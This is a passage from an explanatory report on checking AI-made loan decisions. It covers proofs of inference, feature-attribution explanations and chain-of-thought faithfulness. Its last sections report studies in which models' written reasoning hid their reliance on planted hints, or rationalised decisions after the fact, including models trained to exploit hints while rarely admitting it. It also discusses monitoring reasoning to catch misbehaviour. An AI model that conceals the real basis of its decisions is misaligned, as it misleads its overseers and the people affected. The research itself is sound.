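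With this method, the model runs at nearly its usual speed and in its usual number format. But the checker must trust the hardware vendor and the way the protected environment was built, as Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) observe in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. Anyone who obtained the vendor's signing keys could attest to a machine that does not exist. The checker must also trust that nobody has extracted the key from this particular chip. That is harder to believe when the party under suspicion, whether the lender or the company it pays for hosting, has the chip in its own building.

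AI companies also have their own reasons to use this technology. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has described with Pattern Labs a design called Confidential Inference, in which only servers verified as trustworthy can decrypt data. The design is meant to protect customers' information and Anthropic's model weights from theft. Anthropic therefore wants the protection to work, whereas a lender trying to hide a swapped model would want it to fail.

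*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds the same divide across twenty ways of governing AI systems in use, including attestation. Commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them, but Ansari considers these ready only if the organisation running the model cooperates. None was adequate against an uncooperative operator with the resources of a state.

### Checking some of the steps

An auditor who doesn't want to trust a chip can ask for evidence about the computation itself. Anchuri and colleagues have the server commit to its entire *trace*, the list of all the values it computed between the prompt and the answer, using a Merkle tree like the one for log entries. The verifier then picks one output value, asks the server to reveal it and the values that feed into it, and checks that the committed weights turn those inputs into that output. It next picks one of the inputs at random and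 repeats the check one layer back, continuing until it reaches the prompt.

The checks have to form a complete path through the model's layers. Anchuri and colleagues first considered testing isolated values, but found that two models often differ noticeably only in their last layers, so a random check in an early layer would usually pass even if the model had been swapped. In their experiments on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, a small language model, checking complete paths caught every substitution of a model with very different behaviour. The server's extra work took milliseconds. The security argument rests partly on a conjecture that it is hard to forge a trace with many consistent paths. Two natural attempts at forgery failed, but a better one may exist.

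If two servers run the model and at least one is honest, a referee can settle a dispute between them by redoing a single step of the computation. The referee finds the first step at which they disagree by repeatedly halving the stretch of computation in question, which takes about 40 rounds for a trillion steps. The steps have to be exactly reproducible, because otherwise rounding differences would cause disputes between honest servers.

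### Proving every step

A full cryptographic proof covers the whole computation, and the checker can verify it without having the weights or trusting the chip. The first step in producing one is to replace the floating-point model with an exact version. Solberg's Sable converts the weights to whole numbers between −127 and 127, specifies how to round every result, and replaces functions like exponentials with fixed tables of whole numbers. F then has one correct answer for any W, x and r, on any computer.

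The provider publishes a commitment to these integer weights. When it answers a request, it runs the exact model, keeps the trace, and commits to the trace as well. For 16,384 tokens through a model of 32 billion weights, the trace contains about 600 billion values, so Sable handles one layer at a time and recomputes values instead of storing them.

The prover now has to show that these values follow from each other. Most of them come from multiplying tables of numbers, and each entry of the product is a long sum. The *sumcheck* protocol lets a verifier check a long sum without adding it up. Suppose the prover claims that g(a, b) = 2a + 3b + 4ab adds up to 14 over the four cases where a and b are each 0 or 1.

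The prover first sums g over b only and sends the result, 8a + 3. The verifier tries a = 0 and a = 1, gets 3 and 11, and confirms that they add up to 14. It then picks a random value for a, say 5, where the prover's formula gives 43. For the second round, the prover sends g with a fixed at 5, which is 23b + 10. The verifier tries b = 0 and b = 1, gets 10 and 33, and confirms that they add up to 43. It picks a random value for b, say 7, where this formula gives 171. Finally, it computes g(5, 7) directly and confirms that it is also 171.

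If the true total is 14 and the prover claims 15, sending 8a + 3 would fail the verifier's first check, so the prover has to send a different straight line. Two different lines cross at most once, so the false line almost certainly gives a wrong number at a random value of a. The prover then has to justify that number in the next round with another false formula, and the verifier's own calculation at the end exposes the error. Sable draws each random value from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities, so there is practically no chance that it draws the crossing point.

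Each round removes one variable and halves the number of terms, so a sum of a million terms takes 20 rounds. In a real proof, g involves the weights and the trace, which the verifier does not have. For the last step, the prover therefore opens its commitments at the random point, giving the values there and proving that they match what it committed to. For each function that Sable replaced with a table, the prover uses a *lookup argument* to show that every input-output pair in the trace appears in that table.

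The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime, about 2.1 billion in Sable. This makes fraud possible, because a false sum can look right once it wraps around, as 8 + 7 gives 3 on a clock. Solberg prevents this by proving that the values stay within limits that keep any sum from wrapping around.

The provider can do all this without a verifier present. It obtains each "random" value by hashing everything it has sent so far, so it can't choose the value to suit itself. The result is a file that anyone can check, even years later. Solberg calculates an error of about 2⁻¹⁰³, which is roughly the chance that any one attempt to pass off a false statement would succeed.

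### From fifteen minutes to six cents

Until recently, such proofs took too much computation for almost any practical use. Xia and colleagues report that zkLLM, one of the first systems for large language models, published in 2024, took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. Proving each new token separately would have taken days for a single answer. Newer systems run the finished answer through the model in one pass and prove all the positions together.

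Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. Solberg proved the computation of 4,096 tokens by Qwen2.5-32B, a Chinese model with public weights, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, which costs 6.4 cents at public rental prices. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per token and per weight, though part of the gain comes from a newer chip.

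The other system, FlashProve, comes from Anthropic and researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way to detect whether a routing service has swapped in a cheaper model or an attacker has tampered with the tokens on the way to the user. It generates proofs for answers from Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve needs about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and about 94 times as much under the heaviest load tested.

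| | zkLLM (2024) | Sable (2026) | FlashProve (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the model | 13 billion | 32 billion | 400 billion, 17 billion per token |
| GPU time per 1,000 tokens | 392 s | 23 s | 9 s |
| Size of one proof | Under 0.2 MB | 141 MB | 19 MB |
| Tokens that proof covers | 2,048 | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Yes |

The three ran on different chips, so their times are only roughly comparable. The proofs also cover different claims. A Sable proof covers every token of the answer, the sampling, and the rule for when to stop. Solberg reports that a FlashProve proof by default checks only one token, the most probable next one. A stricter setting checks every token of an answer, but by a looser test, and neither setting checks sampling. Solberg is describing a rival system, although the paper also credits FlashProve with smaller proofs and better mathematical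 backing. If the lender's agent gave its decision as a single word, a proof of one token could cover the decision, but the reasons in the letter would need the stricter setting.

FlashProve has computer-checked proofs that its protocol rejects false claims and hides the weights. Pogorelec notes Anthropic's caveat that the team does not promise that the system's paper, formal protocol and running code all match.

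Based on Sable's figures, a lender that makes a million loan decisions a year, with 4,096 tokens for each, would pay about 64,000 dollars to prove them all. The work would occupy three GPUs all year. The proofs would fill about 141 terabytes, and checking them would take one processor core 220 days. Payslips and bank statements may well run to more than 4,096 tokens. A proof for 16,384 tokens takes 398 seconds, which at the same rental price would raise the total to about 275,000 dollars, or less than 30 cents per loan.

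The lender might not need to prove every decision. It could record all million in a tamper-evident log, and an auditor could choose 10,000 at random for proof, at a cost of 640 dollars. If the lender had tampered with one decision in every thousand, the sample would almost certainly include some of them. The chance of catching a single altered decision in the year would be 1%. An applicant who suspects that the lender tampered with her decision could request a proof of it and pay the 6.4 cents herself.

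This cost applies only to models whose weights are already public. Every Sable proof reveals a few of the committed numbers, and Solberg calculates that anyone who collected about 19,000 proofs could reconstruct the entire model. A lender using a closed model would need a system such as FlashProve, whose commitment takes 39 minutes to prepare and covers about 16 million requests.

### The price of exactness

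A proof about the integer version of a model establishes nothing about the original, so the lender has to make its decisions with the integer version, which is somewhat worse.

Solberg found that the two agreed on the most probable next token at 86.3% of positions in Wikipedia text. The integer version's *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, was 8.3% higher. An 8-bit format that many providers already use increased perplexity by 0.7%. FlashProve's integer model disagreed with its 16-bit original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

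These differences may matter less for finished answers than for single tokens, since two wordings can express the same decision. Sable's integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on a broad exam of academic subjects and within 1.7 points on school mathematics problems. Neither test involves loans. If the lender had tested the original model for errors or for bias against some group of applicants, it would have to repeat those tests on the integer version, because the proofs apply only to that version.

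In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to remove the problem by proving ordinary floating-point runs. The proof shows that each operation stayed within stated rounding limits, rather than that it produced one exact answer. In tests on five models, none of about 3.8 million honest pieces of computation exceeded the limits. Those tests do not establish whether the limits are tight enough to stop a dishonest provider, who could try to use the leeway in each operation to change the outcome of an almost tied decision.

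### Outside the equation

A valid proof does not settle every doubt about W, x and y. The commitment identifies a file of weights, but the model in that file may be bad. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026), which proves a model's layers one by one, expressly excludes training, poisoned data and attacks on the model itself. The other proofs of inference have the same limit. If somebody had planted a backdoor in the weights before the lender committed to them, the proof would confirm that the backdoored model had run correctly. The commitment is more useful when an independent tester has examined that exact file, because proofs can then show that the model in service is the one that passed.

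The bureau's figure of 12,000 euros in the prompt would be wrong even if the bureau had signed it. The prompt, x, also includes the lender's instructions, and the lender could tell the model to be strict with one applicant and lenient with the next. Both decisions would have valid proofs under the same commitment to W. To get the procedural regularity that Kroll and his co-authors had in mind, the lender would have to commit to its instructions too, and an auditor would have to check that every prompt began with them.

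Finally, y can be wrong even if the model is good and everything in the prompt is true. An applicant who earns 30,000 euros and owes 9,000 has a debt-to-income ratio of 30%, which is under the lender's limit. If the model gets the division wrong and refuses him, the proof will still verify, because the committed weights did produce that refusal.

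## Explanations that relate inputs to outputs

Even if the lender can prove that its model produced the refusal, it may not be able to tell the applicant which of her details led to it. Engineers usually find out by changing the model's inputs and seeing how the output changes. They can do this without understanding the model's inner workings or relying on any reasons the model generates for its output. They call each result a *local post-hoc explanation*. It is local because it concerns a single decision, and post-hoc because a separate program computes it afterwards.

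Most of these methods work better on models that take a row of figures than on models that read documents. So suppose the lender replaces its agent with a scoring model that takes two figures, or *features*: yearly income and unpaid debts. The model returns a score between 0 and 1, and the lender refuses anyone who scores below 0.50. The woman earns 30,000 euros, the credit bureau still wrongly reports a debt of 12,000, and her score is 0.35.

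### SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, divides the credit or blame for a score among the features. It uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for sharing a team's winnings among its players.

The software first estimates what score the model would give with less information. To leave out the woman's debts, it keeps her income, replaces her debts with those of many other applicants in turn, and averages the resulting scores.

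| What the software knows about her | Average approval score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 |
| Income only | 0.60 |
| Debt only | 0.30 |
| Income and debt | 0.35 |

It then reveals the features one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much each one changes the score. If income comes first, it raises the score from 0.50 to 0.60 (+0.10), and debt then lowers it to 0.35 (−0.25). If debt comes first, it lowers the score from 0.50 to 0.30 (−0.20), and income then raises it to 0.35 (+0.05). A feature's *Shapley value* is its average change over all the orders. For income that is (0.10 + 0.05) / 2 = +0.075, and for debt it is (−0.25 − 0.20) / 2 = −0.225.

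Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give the general formula for feature j out of d features:

Φⱼ = Σ [ |J|! · (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J) ]

The sum runs over every set J of features that leaves out j. |J| is the number of features in J, and v(J) is the average score when the software receives only those features. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in J come before j. With two features, it is always 1/2. With 20 features, there are more than a million possible sets of features, so programs usually estimate the values.

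The woman's two values add up to −0.15, which is exactly the difference between the average score of 0.50 and her own 0.35. The values would still add up exactly if the bureau had reported a debt of 120,000 euros. SHAP doesn't check whether its inputs are correct, so it can't reveal that she owes nothing.

Filling in features separately also creates applicants who could not exist, such as someone with a tiny salary and an enormous income tax bill. Günther and colleagues study a simple case where two features always have the same value. They prove that changing a model's scores only for impossible combinations can give it the Shapley values of another model while leaving every real prediction the same, which a dishonest lender could exploit.

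*LIME*, which Marco Ribeiro and two co-authors published in 2016, approximates the model near one application with a much simpler model, called a *local surrogate*. The program makes many slightly altered copies of the application and gets the model's score for each. It then fits a straight-line formula to the scores, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. A typical result is that each extra 1,000 euros of debt lowers the score by 0.04.

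LIME's result depends on how much the copies differ from the original. Suppose a second scoring model has learned the lender's policy, so that its score drops sharply where debts exceed a third of income and is flat on either side. For someone who earns 30,000 euros, the drop comes at 10,000 euros of debt. If the copies have debts of 11,000 to 13,000 euros and incomes of 29,000 to 31,000, they all get the same score, and LIME will give neither feature any weight. If the debts range from 2,000 to 22,000 euros, it will give debt a large weight.

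A *counterfactual explanation* is a changed input that would have led to the opposite decision. With the second model, the lender could tell the woman that it would have approved her with debts of 10,000 euros, or with an income of 36,000. Günther and colleagues call a counterfactual *weak* if it changes the decision and *strong* if, in addition, no closer input would do so. If a euro of income and a euro of debt count equally in measuring closeness, the strong counterfactual here is an income of 30,600 euros with debts of 10,200, a combination few people would think of. Most programs search for a close input without proving that it is the closest, so their counterfactuals are guaranteed only to change the decision.

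### Faithful or merely plausible

An explanation is *plausible* if it sounds right to the person who reads it. "Your debts are too high" is plausible to anyone who has dealt with a bank, even if the model actually refused the woman because of her postcode. Researchers sometimes test for plausibility when they mean to test for faithfulness. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, note that people often judge explanations of image classifiers by whether the highlighted pixels look sensible.

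To measure faithfulness, researchers change the features named in an explanation and see how the model's output changes. The four scores in the table are enough to calculate two common measures. Both use the refusal score, which is 1 minus the approval score. The woman's full application has a refusal score of 0.65. *Comprehensiveness* is how much that score falls when the named features are removed. Removing debt lowers it to 0.40, a fall of 0.25. *Sufficiency* is how much the score falls when only the named features are kept, so a low number is good. Keeping only debt raises the score by 0.05, to 0.70. Both results support "debt" as the explanation. Both count against "income", because removing income raises the refusal score by 0.05 and keeping only income lowers it by 0.25.

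*Infidelity* applies to explanations that give each feature a number. It treats these numbers as predictions of how the score will change when a tester alters the features, and averages the squared errors. In the first loan model, removing debt alone changes the score by 0.25, while the size of debt's Shapley value is 0.225. The figures for income are 0.05 and 0.075. Each value is off by 0.025, although together they account exactly for the change from removing both features.

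These measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* expresses eight of the measures in common terms and proves this for the three above. The proof compares three explanations of a model with four features that gives a score of 20 when all four are present.

| Explanation | Features it ranks highest | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
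|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First and second | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | Second and third | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | Third and fourth | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Explanation A predicts exactly what happens when a tester removes any single feature. Removing the first feature lowers the score most, by 12. But the features work together, and the first two on their own produce a score of only 1. Explanation A is therefore the best of the three by infidelity and the worst by the other two measures. The paper concludes that no measure is right for every purpose, and that whoever picks one has to justify the choice by the explanation's purpose.

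The choice affects borrowers in the United States, where creditors must give a refused applicant the "principal reasons". Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with a form of Shapley value that compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. They tested the idea on an invented applicant. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to her risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley rule splits the 4 points equally between credit history and credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either of the omitted items would remove all 4 points. If the figure for credit use were wrong, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

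Ranking each item by the effect of correcting it alone does not solve the problem. Suppose a penalty applies whenever either of two items is bad, and both are. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking would show neither item as having any effect.

### What one explanation rules out

An applicant's adviser wants to use the explanation of the applicant's score to predict how the model treats other people. Günther and colleagues work out when this is possible for tabular data. They imagine a reader who starts with a set of models that the lender might be using. Learning the applicant's score rules out any model that would have given a different score, and learning the explanation rules out any remaining model with a different explanation. The explanation is *informative* if this last step excludes a previously possible pattern of predictions for a random sample of other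 applicants, and uninformative otherwise.

The results depend on how complicated the model might be. Some concern *decision trees*, which sort applicants by a series of yes-or-no questions such as "debts above 10,000 euros?". The *depth* of a tree is the most questions it can ask about one applicant. Other results concern *anchors*, which are rules such as "income below 32,000 euros and debts above 11,000", reported with the share of matching applicants who get the same decision.

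| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the reader knows the model is |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the score at the applicant's figures | Any smooth function | A function whose slope is limited and changes at a limited rate |
| SHAP | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | | A tree of any depth |
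| Weak counterfactual | A tree of any depth, or any smooth function | A tree of limited depth |
| Strong counterfactual | | A tree of any depth, or any smooth function |

The proof for SHAP uses the fact that the woman's Shapley values depend only on the model's average score and on its scores for people who share at least one exact figure with her, such as an income of exactly 30,000 euros. A tree of unlimited depth can put each of the other sampled applicants in a tiny box and give each box any score without changing those quantities, so her Shapley values are compatible with any treatment of the others. A tree with at most three splits on any path can give at most eight different scores, so it can't give each of many applicants an arbitrary score. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them.

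The proof assumes that figures vary continuously, so that almost no two applicants share one. Real incomes and debts are often round numbers, which weakens the result for loans. The definition is also strict, because it counts only what a reader can rule out with certainty. An anchor that holds for 99.9% of matching applicants is formally uninformative for deep trees, since everyone in the sample might be an exception. An adviser who knew of the anchor could still predict the decision for the next matching applicant with great confidence. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for tasks such as finding bugs. They are concerned with high-stakes decisions, where people expect to rely on what they infer.

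### Checking explanations from outside

A lender could also make up its explanations. An applicants' association without access to the model might try to detect this by pooling the decisions and explanations its members received.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg analyse this situation by treating each explanation as a region around the applicant plus a simple rule that should match the model within that region. LIME and anchors fit this description, but SHAP does not, because it specifies neither a region nor a rule. An explanation is bad if its rule fails to match the model for more than a chosen share of the people in its region. The auditor wants to estimate how many explanations are bad.

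The auditor can test a rule only on people who fall in its region. If each region covers one applicant in 100,000 and the association has 10,000 files, about nine out of ten explanations can't be tested on any other file. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that, in the worst case, the number of files an auditor needs grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share of applicants in the smallest region. With too few files, any auditing method will give a wrong estimate at least a third of the time for some model and set of explanations. They also give a method that succeeds with a number of files that grows at this rate, so auditing is feasible when the regions are large.

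The proof of the first theorem constructs two groups of models. About half the explanations are bad in the first group and slightly more are bad in the second, but a few files from any region look the same in both. The proof concerns auditors who want to estimate the share of bad explanations to within about two percentage points. A cruder check might need fewer files.

The region an explanation covers can become tiny as the number of features grows. In one example, all applicants lie on three nested spheres, and those on the middle sphere get the opposite decision from everyone else. A straight-line explanation for someone on the outer sphere is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3¹⁻ᵈ of all applicants, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one applicant in a billion.

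Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that only an auditor with more access to the model can verify explanations in such cases. Even just letting the auditor submit invented applications would help a great deal, because the auditor could then create as many test cases in a region as the check required.

### Four conditions that cannot all hold

These results cover particular kinds of explanation. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a limit for every kind. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program could use it to compute, as precisely as anyone likes, the probability that the model gives to each possible output. For an input x, an output y and an explanation e, measured in bits, they show that:

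−log₂ Q(y|x) + L·|e| + 2 log₂(L·|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

Q(y|x) is the probability that the model assigns to y. If y is the right output, a good model makes the first term small. The term is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and about 10 bits for one in a thousand. The explanation has |e| characters of up to L bits each, so its length is roughly L·|e| bits. C(y|x) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the output, the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. The constant c is the same for every model, input and output.

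The proof uses compression. Anyone who knows the model's probabilities can use a standard code that gives likely outputs short codewords, of about −log₂ Q(y|x) bits. The explanation contains those probabilities, so the explanation and the codeword together describe y. Their combined length must therefore be at least that of the shortest program for y, apart from the constant. The logarithmic term accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends.

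A complex environment, good performance, a short explanation and complete faithfulness therefore can't all occur together. Suzuki and Wang treat shortness as a minimum condition for understanding. A model's weights, for example, are a completely faithful explanation of it, but 7 billion weights of 8 bits each come to 56 billion bits. Someone who read day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year, so reading the weights would take 14 years.

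The inequality is weak for a single loan decision. A program that prints "refuse" is only a few characters long, whatever the application contains, so the right-hand side is tiny. The inequality matters only for long outputs, or many decisions taken together, that no short rule can produce from the inputs.

A complex output does not always need a long explanation. If the right output is a record of 1,000 coin tosses, its complexity is about 1,000 bits, but even the best possible model gives it a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the first term accounts for all 1,000 bits. The explanation "every sequence is equally likely" is short and completely faithful. But if the right output is one fixed string of 1,000 bits with no pattern, a perfect model gives it a probability of 1, so the first term is zero and the explanation needs about 1,000 bits.

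Suzuki and Wang recognise this objection and reply that the first term does not generally absorb all the complexity. How much it absorbs for human language is an open question, because nobody can compute C. Their historical evidence is that programs did not write acceptable text until they became very large. The inequality also applies only to completely faithful explanations and sets no limit on nearly faithful ones, which Suzuki and Wang leave to later work.

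### One question at a time

Suzuki and Wang advise giving up complete faithfulness and explaining only what matters for the purpose. The woman may only want to know whether the lender would have approved her if the bureau had reported no debt. The lender can find out by setting the debt to zero and rerunning the model, with the same random draws if the model uses any. The answer is short and exactly true of her case, though it reveals almost nothing about other applicants. Verifiable inference could also let her check the second run.

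The drawback is that someone has to think of the right input to change. If the model also penalised her for her postcode, a test that changed only the debt would not reveal it.

### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop using after-the-fact explanations for high-stakes decisions and choose models they can read. Günther and colleagues quote her as saying that such explanations can be "misleading and often wrong". A ten-line scorecard is its own explanation, so the explanation can't differ from the model. Rudin also argues that for tables of meaningful figures, readable models are often about as accurate as opaque ones. If that is true of the lender's data, the lender has little reason to use anything other than a readable model for the final decision.

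A *generalised additive model* is more flexible than a scorecard but still readable. It has one curve for each feature, and it scores an applicant by adding up the heights of the curves at her figures. SHAP works especially well for these models, because a feature's Shapley value is the height of its curve at her figure minus the curve's average height. But Günther and colleagues show that even these Shapley values are uninformative if the curves can have any number of steps, because nothing about the height at 30,100 euros can then be inferred from the height at 30,000. The lender would have to publish the curves, or at least guarantee that they have few steps.

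A ten-line scorecard cannot read a bank statement, but the lender could have a language model copy the income and debts from the documents, then use a published rule to make the decision. The applicant could check the two figures against the documents and apply the rule herself. This cannot work where nobody can write the rule down, as with an agent that advises a government on which banks to rescue.

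### Certified bounds

Another reply is to accept some error in an explanation and guarantee an upper limit on it. Anyone who can query the model freely can get such a guarantee by sampling. For example, the explanation might be the rule that the model refuses everybody with an income below 32,000 euros and debts above 11,000. If a tester picks 3,000 such applicants at random and the model refuses them all, the tester can be 95% confident that it refuses at least 99.9% of all applicants the rule covers. Like any test on sampled cases, this one could miss an exception that somebody has planted for a single applicant.

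A limit on how fast the score can change would make a weak counterfactual informative. Suppose a lender with a smoother model proves that a difference of 1,000 euros never changes the score by more than 0.1. It then tells the woman that her score would have been 0.60 with debts of 9,000 euros. Everyone whose figures are within 1,000 euros of that example must score at least 0.50, so the lender would approve them too.

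Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) prove in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* that testing a model's predictions is no substitute for examining what the model responds to. Their proof uses an input that is always zero in the test data. On a loan form, this could be a referral code that every test applicant leaves blank. One model ignores the code, and another gives a higher score to anyone who enters it. The two models make identical predictions on the test data, so no statistic of those predictions, including accuracy and calibration, can distinguish them.

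The paper proposes measuring the model's sensitivity to each feature from its internals, and certifying the model only while these sensitivities stay close to a reference profile. This would expose the second model if the first were the reference. But the certificate limits only the model's drift from the reference, not the error in an explanation. If the reference model already rewarded the referral code, a model with the same secret rule would match it perfectly. The theorem also assumes that the tester leaves the test data unaltered. A tester who thought to fill in the blank field would find the rule without seeing the model's internals.

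### Explanations from a solver

Stronger guarantees are available when a *solver* makes the decision. A solver is a program that searches for choices satisfying a list of formal constraints, or shows that none exist. *Why Not?* (Khan, 2026) uses one to explain schedules for satellites that photograph the Earth. The solver selects which customers' requests to fulfil, given limits on time, onboard storage and contact with ground stations.

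To explain why the schedule omits a request, Khan's software adds a constraint that forces the request in. If no schedule is then possible, the software removes the constraints one at a time, restoring only those whose removal makes a schedule possible. The remaining constraints form a minimal conflict, which means that together they rule out the request and all of them are needed to do so. If a schedule with the request is possible but less valuable, the explanation lists the requests it would displace and the value lost. The software can also look for the smallest change that would let the request in, and it then solves the whole problem again to confirm that the change works.

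For the loan, the minimal conflict would be between the demand for approval, the policy, the income of 30,000 euros and the debt of 12,000. Dropping the policy or either figure would make approval possible.

Khan, who works for Serana AI, tested the explanations on one scheduling problem. All 15 checks on the cited constraints succeeded, all 7 proposed changes worked, and the explanations stayed the same when the solver ran with different random seeds. Khan compared them with explanations from a program that worked separately from the solver. That program named a wrong cause in 29% of cases, and it omitted at least one constraint whenever several were jointly responsible.

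The guarantee depends on the constraints being correct, and it covers only decisions that the solver makes. If a language model refused the woman and the lender then ran a solver on its written policy, the result would correctly show that the policy required a refusal, but the language model could still have refused her for a different reason.

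## What a model's stated reasoning and internal activity reveal

In the log for the refused loan, the model wrote what looks like an explanation before giving its decision: "Debt 12,000, income 30,000, ratio 40%. Above the limit." Anyone can read this, unlike a Shapley value. To find out whether it is faithful to how the model reached its decision, a tester can change what the model reads and see what it writes, or examine the model's internal activity while it works.

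### Working step, summary or rationalisation

A model's chain of thought becomes part of its own input. By the time the model writes "Above the limit", its input includes the words "ratio 40%", and it can use them. If it does, the division is a step in reaching the decision, and a different figure would have led to a different decision.

But the model's decision doesn't have to depend on what it has written. The woman's postcode might have determined the refusal before the model wrote a calculation to match. The text would then be a rationalisation, even though the arithmetic is right.

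The text could also be a summary of the model's reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of text: the raw reasoning, a processed version such as the summary that some providers release in its place, and the explanation written for the user. A summary can drop hesitations and self-corrections, and can seem more coherent than the original. A lender that rents its model may receive only the summary, and the applicant's letter is a further step away from the raw reasoning.

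A tester who can edit a model's written reasoning can check whether its answer depends on that reasoning. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested Claude models by cutting their reasoning short, inserting mistakes into it and paraphrasing it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that the answers depended on the reasoning to very different degrees in different tasks. In the loan example, a tester could change "40%" to "20%" and let the model continue. If it still refuses the loan, the written figure probably wasn't decisive. If it approves, the figure mattered, although the postcode may still have influenced what the model originally wrote.

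Contradictory questions can expose a rationalisation without any editing. Suppose the lender asks the model whether to approve an application, then separately asks whether to refuse it, and gets "yes" with a plausible argument both times. At least one argument must be wrong, and both may have been made to fit the "yes". *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for such inconsistencies on standard test questions, with no planted hints. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

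### Planting a hint

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, is the best-known test of faithfulness. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so faithful reasoning should have mentioned it. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so length is not evidence of faithfulness.

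Chen and colleagues also rewarded models during training for exploiting hints. The models came to use the hints more, but their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the basic test on 12 models with public weights, some released in early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to a wrong answer. In one hint, a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and in another, the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, and a second method searched for telltale phrases and passed unclear cases to three other models. Young also used a cruder keyword search to check whether the final answer mentioned the hint.

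| Model | Reasoning relied openly on the hint (Sonnet 4) | The same, by the second method | Final answer mentioned the hint (keywords) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | 29.8% |

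Model size predicted little about whether the reasoning disclosed a hint, and the type of hint mattered more. Sonnet 4 classified the reasoning as disclosing the hint in 79% of cases when the hint was based on stolen answers, but in only 36% when it was based on the tested model's own supposed earlier answer.

These percentages are hard to apply to other settings. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the first study and 75% in Young's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a possibly updated model and a broader standard of judging. The two methods in the table were applied to the same transcripts, yet their results differ by 31 points on Qwen3.5-27B. If a lender advertised its model as "90% faithful", that figure would depend on the hints and the judge as much as on the model.

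Young interprets the last column as a sign that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it in their answers. That seems too strong, since the prompt asked for one choice out of four, and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning before it. Either way, an applicant gets the letter and not the reasoning, so she may never see the one sentence that mentions the decisive factor.

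A lender could run this test on its loan agent by adding a branch employee's remark, such as "seemed unreliable", to applications that the agent would otherwise approve. If refusals rise, the remark influenced them, regardless of the reasoning text. If the remark also appears in that text, the lender has some support for the claim that a factor listed there was used in the decision. The woman's case is harder to assess because nobody planted anything in her application and nobody knows which factors the reasoning text should have included. The absence of her postcode from the text is weak evidence that it did not affect the decision.

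### When the model needs to write things down

Following a hint takes so little computation that a model can do it without writing anything down. A typical language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take in a row before producing the next token. If a harder task needs more steps, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues on these grounds that reading a model's reasoning can reveal misbehaviour even if the reasoning is an imperfect record. The paper's 41 authors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, and its subtitle calls the opportunity "new and fragile".

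They had *monitorability* in mind, which is whether a person or program that reads the reasoning can detect a particular behaviour. This is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, because the text can omit a lot as long as it includes what the reader is looking for.

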